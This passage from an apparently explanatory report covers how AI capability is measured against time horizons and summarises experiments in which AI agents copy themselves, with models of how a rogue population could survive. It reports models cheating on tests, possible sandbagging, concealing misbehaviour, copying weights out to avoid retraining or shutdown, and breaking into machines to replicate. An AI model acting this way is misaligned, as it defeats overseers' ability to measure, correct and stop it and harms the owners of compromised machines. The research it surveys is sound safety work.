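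Another omission has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for the failed ones would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the time horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast, but a company would have good reason to contest it if it could determine whether the company's model was legal.

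Task difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator who raised a limit by the same multiple each time would allow small improvements at some steps and very large ones at others.

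One might instead define the time horizon as the task length at which a model stops doing better than people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows that this definition can give implausibly large values, in this case about 840,000 years. If the success rates of people and models fall at nearly the same speed, the two curves cross only at a very long task length or not at all.

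### What counts as a success

The measure had a more serious problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating attempts.

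| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had tried. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for cheating, a skill that a regulator worried about loss of control might care about, because a model that can get hold of a hidden answer key may also be good at getting around other restrictions.

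METR also thinks the amount of cheating can depend on the prompt and on the exact wording of a task. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models. Its own measurement couldn't settle this, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### Longer tasks and messier work

METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length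 is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so METR has extended the measure's range but has not solved the problem of what to compare the models with.

In the update, METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But the best model on this task, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

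Ordinary work gives lower figures than METR's original tasks. OpenAI reported in November that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help. That would put the 50% point for this work at a few hours at most. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Earlier in the year, METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the code changes that had passed an automatic test.

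The investor Ramez Naam thinks these gaps discredit the best-known forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task their models can complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long. The difference is too large to dismiss, though part of it may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general index of ability into time horizons that METR never measured.

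For a limit aimed at loss of control, though, the lower figures may not be the right ones. Breaking into a computer is more like a programming test than like choosing a research topic, because the agent finds out at once whether it has succeeded. A model could be very capable at this kind of work even if it didn't do an employer's work well.

### Running a simulated business

Some tests check whether an agent stays coherent over a long run, without converting the result into hours of human work. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. None of this is difficult on any single day, but a full run can take more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text.

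Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the game finished with $844. But every model had runs that broke down. In one, Claude treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them. Newer models do much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a later version of the game that simulates a whole year.

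A simulation can also overstate a model's ability. When Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Real customers had talked it into discounts, which simulated customers would probably do less often.

Vending-Bench is better than METR's tasks at detecting an agent that gradually loses track of what it is doing, since METR's tasks end sooner and a program scores only the result. It is worse at showing how hard a problem the agent can solve, because much of the work repeats and an agent could do well by simply reordering whatever sold well last week. The score also depends heavily on the rules of the simulation, so it would be hard for a regulator to justify prohibiting any model that earns more than, say, $10,000 in it.

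### When a model recognises the test

METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, and Andon Labs thought Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that its shop was a simulation. When a model recognizes a test, the results are less reliable, especially if the test measures propensity (what the model tends to do) but also if it measures ability. A low score might be very weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model could have failed on purpose. A high score is still good evidence if the testers have ruled out cheating, since a model can't pretend to solve a hard problem.

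This matters a great deal for a limit, because companies could benefit from low scores. Developers normally want their models to do well on benchmarks, and METR helps by choosing suitable scaffolding for each model on separate practice tasks and checking that the model had enough tokens to finish. If a company needed a low score to sell its product, it would have a reason to supply poor tools and a small token budget. The model might also fail on purpose, and because there are so few long tasks, it would only have to fail a few of them to lower its score.

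Testers can look for this by comparing test results with the same model's behaviour in everyday use, or by reading its reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and had not penalised the model for what it wrote there. Such penalties would have taught it to hide its intentions. OpenAI also shared internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, but said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that no result would clearly show developers that a model is safe.

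### What a regulator could measure

The time horizon can still be one input to a decision. In 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. Based on this estimate and the absence of any important change in the model's design or training, METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Even the top of the range was far below anything METR considered dangerous, so the uncertainty mattered little, though it would matter much more for a model close to the limit.

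A cautious regulator could apply a limit to the top of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate. Under a limit of eight hours at 50% success, Claude Opus 4.5 would have failed in January 2026. Its central estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, but its interval ran up to about 12 hours, and on the older task set it had run up to 21 hours. Such a rule would give companies a reason to pay for better measurement, since more models would pass if the intervals were narrower. The regulator would have to fix the tasks, the tools, the token budget and the treatment of cheating in advance, and would need the legal right to publish its findings. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

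Time horizons may not remain usable in their present form for much longer. The forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that most jobs that take people more than 16 hours are not self-contained, which makes them hard to turn into tests. It mentions possible replacements, such as using AI judges to estimate a task's difficulty or observing agents at work, but many of these would not measure ability in human hours.

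Measuring whether a model can do specific dangerous jobs, such as keeping a copy of itself running, would be more practical than limiting the length of all jobs. A regulator could also require companies to record how long their agents work without human intervention and the number of actions they take in a row, which Osogami would limit. These records describe how people use a model and don't depend on the model performing as well as it can in a test. Inspectors inside a company can see more, but METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

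None of these methods measures the optimisation horizon, which Cohen's proposal would restrict. A model trained with MONA and one trained on every reward up to the end of a week-long task could have identical time horizons. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine how the developers trained them, and could still miss a long-term objective learned by imitation.

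## How close are models to copying themselves without help?

Researchers have directly tested whether models can copy themselves to another machine, one of the few dangerous tasks tested this way. In the first tests, in 2023, agents completed only the easy parts. By May 2026, open-weight models were breaking into machines prepared for the experiments and setting up working copies of themselves there, and some of those copies made further copies. But none of the experiments that covered the whole process required a model to find hardware on the open internet or pay for it.

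### The first tests

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals (the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR) built four agents from the language models of the time. They gave the agents 12 tasks, including getting a server on Amazon's cloud and installing a language model on it. The agents had no access to their own weights, so the task used GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. Each task was scored separately, and the agents completed only the easiest. The researchers didn't think this gave much assurance about the next generation of models.

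Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in early 2024 on what it called self-proliferation. According to Pan and colleagues, the tasks included getting a machine on Google's cloud, installing the open-weight model Mistral-7B, and setting up a simple web-browsing agent. Where Gemini failed, the testers estimated how much help it needed by having an expert choose among several actions it proposed. This distinguishes a model that needs one hint from one that needs constant guidance.

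OpenAI ran comparable tasks on o1 in December 2024 and on o3-mini in February 2025. Its models had to create a Bitcoin wallet and install Mistral-7B, but did not have to copy an agent's scaffolding. Both companies concluded that their models could do only a few of the important tasks, and that self-replication was still far off.

### Eleven systems out of 32

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai disagreed. In December 2024 they reported that an agent using Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, had made a running copy of itself in half its trials. An agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, had done so in 90%.

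Pan and colleagues extended the work to 32 models in March 2025, with ten trials each. The agent started on a machine that held its weights and code. The researchers gave it valid login details for a service that would allocate a second machine and told it to replicate itself there, but didn't give it a procedure. They deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to work out what was missing. Models with more than 30 billion weights had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A trial succeeded if both the model and the program around it were running on the second machine and the copy answered a greeting.

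Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Mistral Large and a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A version of Qwen2.5 with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in three out of ten. More capable models generally did better, and no system succeeded if its model scored below 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability.

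The agents typically began with a vague plan and added detail as they ran into problems. By the end of a successful trial, the plan had about 30 parts on average. Some agents solved problems in ways the researchers found worrying, such as stopping other programs that were in the way.

Eleven may be an undercount. A system that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may have failed by chance. But the agents had an easy start, because a second machine was available to anyone with the right login details and nobody was trying to stop the copy.

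### Why the companies had found less

Pan and colleagues think the companies did not draw out their models' full abilities. They point out that OpenAI and DeepMind published few details of their scaffolding, so nobody could check it. Before the model acted, the Fudan scaffolding made it write out what it understood, what was still missing and its plan for the next three steps. The Fudan models also ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards, which makes it harder to explain the difference in results by general ability.

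Scaffolding probably explains part of the gap, since later experiments found that it matters a lot. The comparison with DeepMind is weaker because Gemini 1.0 was about nine months older than Qwen2.5. The tasks also differed, though Pan and colleagues argue that theirs covered the same kinds of work and was harder in one respect, because the copy had to be a complete system that could in principle replicate again. An open-weight model installed without its scaffolding can't do that. But Fudan's login service was a simplified imitation on a local network, and a commercial cloud provider's website has many more places for an agent to get stuck.

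Both results could therefore be correct. The Fudan team showed that fairly ordinary models could copy themselves when hardware was readily available to them, while the companies found that their own agents still had trouble with some of the work surrounding the copying.

### Why the parts overstate the whole

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, covers that surrounding work in more detail. Black and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families, simulating outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers where they could. The tasks ranged from sending a cryptocurrency payment to keeping control of a network of machines.

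The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. Models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They struggled to pass identity checks, keep hold of hardware and get model weights past realistic defences. Black and colleagues concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

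Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%. A model could therefore meet the standard on a task that it nearly always fails.

A further problem arises when an agent has to do all the tasks one after another. The chance of completing a sequence is the product of the chances for each step:

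P(all) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

An agent can look very reliable on every step and still usually fail the whole job. If it has a 90% chance of success on each of ten independent steps, it would complete all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete the job 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each step.

If the agent can retry each failed step once, and the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, its chance of success per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 90%. But the agent has to notice that it has failed, and the failure must not alert anyone or break something the agent needs. Retrying also helps little when the same obstacle stops the agent every time.

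From these scores, Black and colleagues claim only that a model that can't do all the components probably can't replicate, and that a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. Even the first claim needs some care, because some failures may have had little to do with ability. Some models reported finishing a task without having done anything, skipped parts that seemed ethically doubtful, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated.

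In the institute's later measurements, the score for self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

### Do models copy themselves unprompted?

In all the tests described so far, researchers asked the models to copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models would try to do so unasked. According to Air and colleagues' summary, over half the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster run with Kubernetes, widely used software that starts and stops copies of programs on a group of computers.

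Kubernetes is designed to start copies of programs, so the task probably required only modest skill. The result is more interesting as evidence of what models do when they have the means to copy themselves. An agent that starts too many copies of itself inside its operator's cluster has overstepped but not escaped, because the operator can still stop all of them from one place.

In other experiments, models copied themselves when faced with retraining or shutdown. In 2024, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Air and colleagues report that it then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without such documents. Pan and colleagues saw a few systems replicate without an explicit instruction after discovering, during an unrelated task, that someone intended to shut them down.

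Without such a trigger, the behaviour has been rare. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment on agents with conflicting assignments, the agents released self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. This came closer to an unprompted case, since nothing in the agents' assignment called for the malware. It is still weak evidence about models copying themselves, because such malware is far smaller than a model.

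### Breaking in, then copying

Pan's agents had a login for the second machine. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested an agent without one. They gave the agent the address of a machine running a web application with one deliberate weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of the machine, copy a model and its scaffolding across, and get the copy running. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered a request.

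Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. The researchers tested three generations of Claude Opus, released over nine months. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (36 runs) | Opus 4.5 (37 runs) | Opus 4.6 (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
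| Full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights copied across | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Model started on the target | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered a request | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

A test of hacking alone would have found almost no difference between the three models. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but then couldn't get the copy to answer. Most of the improvement was in ordinary technical work like this. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise.

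OpenAI's models improved less evenly. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never completed the job in a combined 132 runs, while GPT-5.4 completed it in 12 of 36 runs and refused another 46 times. Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15% and Opus 4.6's from 81% to 73%. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, but the lower rates are closer to what someone would get by simply giving these models the same instructions.

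The open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse. Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer and less than a quarter of the size, succeeded in 33% while running on a single chip. After taking control of the target, the larger model often failed to start the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. It started one in only 15 of 30 runs, compared with 27 of 28 for the smaller model.

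Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could repeat the attack. They saved the state of a successful copy, started new runs from it against a different target, and repeated the process with a copy that succeeded there. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third. If the same rates applied to an unbroken chain, about one attempt in 1,000 would get through all three machines. The experiment didn't show how rare this would be, because the researchers in effect supplied retries by starting each later stage from a saved success.

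Qwen3.6-27B also copied itself in an unbroken chain from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland, then to India. It broke in by a different route each time, without human intervention, and the chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. A single demonstration can't give a success rate, but it does show that the whole process is possible.

The targets were much easier to attack than well-run servers. They had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no monitoring for intruders, and breaking into the application led unusually directly to control of the machine. Every target also had the powerful chips that the copy needed, and the agent knew where to find each target. Air and colleagues think, but did not test, that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such chips.

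The results may also understate what these models can do, because the scaffolding wasn't tuned for the open-weight models and no model was trained for the task. Runs that failed after the handover usually did so because the agent ran out of working memory or a transfer took too long.

### A worm that keeps trying

In June the University of Toronto's experimental worm had to find its own targets within a test network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes 15 runs on an isolated network of 33 simulated hosts, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. The researchers gave the hosts weaknesses that are common in real companies. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one chip, and each run lasted seven days with nobody intervening.

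On average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62% of the network). The copies reached five generations on average and seven at most. Guan and colleagues also say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of the 31.3 weaknesses it identified on average, not the share of hosts.

The worm is a real example of both multiplication and retrying. Clark puts its success rates at about 80% for detecting a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for making the copy, which multiply to about 37% for a complete attack. The worm still reached 62% of the hosts, probably in large part because new copies retried hosts where earlier ones had failed. A swarm can therefore be much more effective than you would expect from one agent's success rate.

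The researchers gave the worm considerable help. They broke its reasoning into small steps, each with its own instructions, and kept a record of its discoveries so that the information would not be lost. They also supplied ready-made tools for copying. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated small models, which often make sensible decisions but lack technical knowledge that a program can look up for them. As evidence, they report that the worm used public descriptions to exploit three weaknesses published after its model's training ended.

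The scaffolding matters when judging whether a model can copy itself without help. A criminal can write the same kind of scaffolding, so the model and scaffolding should be tested together when the concern is deliberate misuse. A model acting on its own initiative would have to build or find the scaffolding itself, and the experiment doesn't show that it could.

Some copies were also incomplete. On hosts without a suitable chip, the worm installed only its scaffolding, which sent questions to a model on another infected machine, so those copies don't meet Pan's separation requirement. The worm also didn't hide itself, because the researchers chose not to give it that ability.

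### Small models on cheap devices

A copy that needs a data-centre chip can run on relatively few machines. Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, therefore investigated whether models could run and spread on much cheaper hardware. Their study, published on 12 October 2026, combines several experiments that are easy to confuse with one another.

In one experiment, researchers connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes and used them to run a model with 26 billion weights at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). The researchers divided up the model and installed it themselves, so the experiment shows that the hardware is sufficient, but not whether a model could copy itself onto it without help.

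Another experiment tested whether a model with nine billion weights could get another model running on nine kinds of hardware that the first had not been prepared for. It succeeded on eight. In *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 identifies the first model as Qwen3.5-9B and the one it installed as Llama 3.1 8B.

The last experiment combined the steps on eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, had to find the devices, get in, install a model with eight billion weights and move on to the next one. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. 量子位 reports that having each generation pass notes to the next about what had gone wrong raised the success rate for installation from 45% to as much as 84%.

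The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) cites critics who object that the experiment did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. They are right by Pan's definition, since GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model and the result depended on a controller that never moved. The researchers call their results an upper bound because the devices needed no password, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

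Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They project that models this small will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Models that carry their own weights from device to device might be possible soon afterwards.

Palisade's results give the projection some support. Qwen3.5-35B never completed a copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31. But progress on this kind of task comes in jumps. Opus's success rate rose from 16% to 81% between models released three months apart, whereas GPT-5.1 was no better than GPT-5. A forecast that assumes a smooth trend could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

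A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on a simplified test would still have to act as the controller while running very slowly on the devices it had taken over. The smallest models are further from copying themselves without help. Saxton ran a model with one billion weights on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model followed its three rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

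### How good is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on replication in October 2026 and rated it "speculative", lower than the "weakly plausible" they gave to self-preservation. They relied on two studies, one providing weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and the other weak evidence that they can't, so they did not conclude either way.

Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered the whole ability, and produced findings that would hold in real use. Majority votes settled disagreements. The reviewers use "speculative" to describe the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is.

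The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out nearly all the progress described here. Palisade's experiments, the Toronto worm and Anthropic's study all used later models. Their results would probably justify a higher rating for the basic ability to break into a weak machine and set up a copy. They would be much weaker evidence on the reviewers' third question, because researchers had built every target and made it vulnerable. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unavoidable. A fully realistic test would mean releasing a self-replicating model onto other people's machines, which no responsible researcher would do.

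The results suggest that several open-weight models can now copy themselves without step-by-step help when they can reach a suitable, poorly defended machine. Whether a copy could then keep itself running is a separate question, and the complete runs did not test whether a model could pay for its own hardware. The table compares the steps in each set of tests, but leaves out Zhang and colleagues, who studied whether models are inclined to copy themselves.

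| Tests | How the model got a machine | What it copied or installed | Did copies make further copies? | Whole sequence in one run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | Cloud provider | GPT-J and an agent program, as separate tasks | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Cloud provider | Mistral-7B and a web-browsing agent, as separate tasks | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2024–25 | Prepared test environment | Mistral-7B, without an agent | No | No |
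| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Login supplied by the researchers | Itself | Not in the main test | Yes |
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated cloud provider | Model weights and an agent program | Tested as a separate task | No |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Broke into a target whose address it had | Itself (open-weight models) or Qwen3.5-122B (Claude and GPT) | Yes, with open-weight models | Yes |
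| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Found and broke into hosts on a test network | Itself, or only its scaffolding on weaker hosts | Yes, up to seven generations | Yes, with copying tools supplied |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Found and entered unprotected emulated devices | A separate, smaller model | Only with a controller running elsewhere | Yes, in simplified form |

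## Would a self-replicating model survive and cause serious harm?

A model that can copy itself might still disappear within days, and one that lasts for years might do little damage. Computer worms have varied in both how long they lasted and how much harm they did. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, spread to millions of Windows computers and was still on roughly 500,000 in 2019, but its creators used them for little more than spam and fake antivirus software. WannaCry's main outbreak in May 2017 lasted four days and cost up to $4 billion.

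Researchers know much less about whether copies of a model would survive than about whether a model can make them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet operate on their own long enough to cause a loss of control, and that persistence had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. In later experiments, models replicated much more capably, but nobody was trying to find and remove the copies in any of the complete runs.

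*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggested that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks that take a person weeks. That threshold seems too high for making a copy, which open-weight models can already do, but it may be about right for keeping a population of copies running while people try to stop them.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) sets out the case for concern. In its scenario, the weights of a capable model get out, and people start running agents that no person or organisation controls. The agents earn or steal money, spend it on computing power and run more copies of themselves. The copies spread across enough hidden clusters of chips that the authorities can't find them all, and eventually there are enough copies to do serious damage.

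METR saw no decisive barrier to a population of self-replicating agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people. One possible source of income it considered was fraud in which criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier and ask for a payment. If the agents captured 5% of this market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Four chips at $3 an hour each, enough to run one copy of a large model, cost about $105,000 a year, so an income of $200 million would keep about 1,900 copies running. Each copy could work around the clock on several jobs at once, so together they could plausibly do the work of thousands of people. Doing the work of millions would take much cheaper models or a lot of stolen hardware. The $200 million figure is also the size of a criminal market, and it doesn't show how much of that market a model could win.

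METR has since studied models inside AI companies. According to Wiblin (2026), METR concluded in May 2026 that the models could start small unauthorised deployments there but would struggle to keep them hidden.

### Growth against removal

A population of copies spreads only if it multiplies faster than people remove it. Suppose that the number of copies would double every *D* days if nobody interfered, and that people remove a fraction *q* of them each day. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the number after *t* days is

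*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × [2^(1/*D*) × (1 − *q*)]^*t*

The population grows if the part in square brackets is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. With a doubling time of four days, the population multiplies by about 1.19 each day before removals. Removing 10% a day lowers this factor to 1.07, and removing 20% lowers it to 0.95.

| Removed each day | What happens to the population | 100 copies after 60 days |
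|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 4 days | About 3.3 million |
| 10% | Doubles in about 10 days | About 5,900 |
| 20% | Halves in about 14 days | About 5 |

The break-even point is just under 16% a day. Defences that are far from perfect can therefore defeat an outbreak, but those just below the break-even point only delay it. Slowing the spread also helps, because the break-even point is about 9% a day when the doubling time is seven days and 29% when it is two.

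Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic expect a replicator on cheap household devices to have a doubling time of days. Four days fits this estimate and falls within the 71 to 150 hours that Anthropic thought the larger of the models it tested would need to prepare one device. But nobody has measured a doubling time on real household networks, and the estimate doesn't cover how fast people would remove the copies. Nolan reports that Anthropic's researchers expect removal to be difficult.

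The formula gives averages, and a small population can die out by chance even when the average is growing. If people remove copies independently of one another, the chance that the descendants of a single copy eventually die out is the removal rate divided by the growth rate. For the 10% case, using continuous rates, this is 0.105/0.173, or about 61%. With ten initial copies, the chance that all their descendants die out is below 1%.

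Defenders may be able to clean only a fixed number of machines a day, not a fixed percentage. If they can clean 1,000 a day, they can contain a population that doubles every four days only while it has fewer than about 5,300 copies. A single copy would take about seven weeks to multiply to that number. Slow growth would give defenders time to prepare only if they noticed the outbreak early.

In a test where nobody removed its copies, the University of Toronto's experimental worm reached an average of about 20 hosts in a week. That means its numbers doubled every day and a half or slightly longer on average, counting copies that used a model on another machine. Guan and colleagues gave every host at least one exploitable weakness and installed no active defences. They acknowledge that a real network would also include well-protected machines, which would slow the worm down, but add that surviving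 copies could break back into machines that people had cleaned.

### What happened to earlier worms and botnets

Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked devices that someone controls remotely) provide the best record of how long unwanted software lasts on other people's machines. The figures below are estimates, and investigators often disagree about them.

| Name | Estimated size | What disrupted it | What happened next |
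|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2008 | 9 to 15 million computers | Companies blocked web addresses it used to receive updates | About 1.7 million infections in 2011 and 400,000 in 2015 |
| Coreflood, 2011 | 2.3 million computers | The FBI acted with a court's permission | Fell by 90% in the United States and 75% worldwide |
| Ramnit, 2015 | 3.2 million computers at its peak | Europol and the company Symantec dismantled it | New infections appeared about nine months later |
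| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 300,000 computers | A researcher triggered an off switch in its code | The main outbreak ended within days |
| Kimwolf, 2026 | Over 2 million devices | Companies repaired the flaw it used to spread | Broke into much smaller botnets |
| XCPE, 2026 | Over 1.3 million TV boxes | Google and its partners took down its servers | Too early to tell |

Several of these grew far faster than Anthropic expects a model to spread. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes Kimwolf as infecting millions of devices "virtually overnight". XCPE didn't need to spread, because a Chinese manufacturer arranged for its TV boxes to load the malicious software when they were first switched on.

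Removal was often very slow. Between 2011 and 2015, the number of Conficker infections fell by about 0.1% a day, net of new infections. Microsoft had released a patch in October 2008, before the worm appeared, but an estimated 30% of Windows PCs still lacked it in January 2009. Conficker's slow decline suggests that owners left to themselves would remove far fewer than 10% of copies a day, though it is a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency.

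Organised operations against botnets worked much better, mostly because the botnets had weak points. A court could order the seizure of their servers, or companies could repair a flaw that most of the infections depended on. The Toronto worm had neither of these weak points, and a self-replicating model might not either.

The companies that worked together against the Conficker worm thought their biggest success was stopping its author from taking control of the infected machines, and their biggest failure was the machines they couldn't clean. That outcome was acceptable with Conficker because an infected computer that receives no instructions does relatively little. But a copy of a model can decide what to do next without hearing from anyone, so it could still act after being cut off from its author.

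Models also have disadvantages as malware. A model with nine billion weights is nearly 5,000 times the size of WannaCry. Running it keeps a cheap device, such as a television, busy for long periods, so the owner might notice that the device has become unusable and unplug it. Copies of a model may therefore be easier to detect than most of the software in the table, at least until models become much smaller.

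### Could a copy pay for its hardware?

A copy on rented hardware, unlike one on a hijacked device, has to earn money to keep running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the basic condition that expected income must cover the cost of running the model, storing its data and making payments. It adds that when a model replicates, its persistence depends on the whole line of copies. One copy can go bankrupt without ending the line if others earn enough to replace it.

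A model that only covers its costs can survive but can't grow in number. If a copy costs $288 a day to run and saves a week's rent before starting another, it needs a surplus of $2,016 for each new copy.

| Income per day | Left over per day | Time to save for another copy |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $12 | 168 days |
| $400 | $112 | 18 days |
| $576 | $288 | 7 days |

Even a copy that earns twice its costs would take a week to pay for another, so copies that rent hardware would spread more slowly than in the four-day example above. At small profit margins, the population would barely grow, and a modest rate of account closures would shrink it. Competition from legitimate AI workers would tend to keep margins small.

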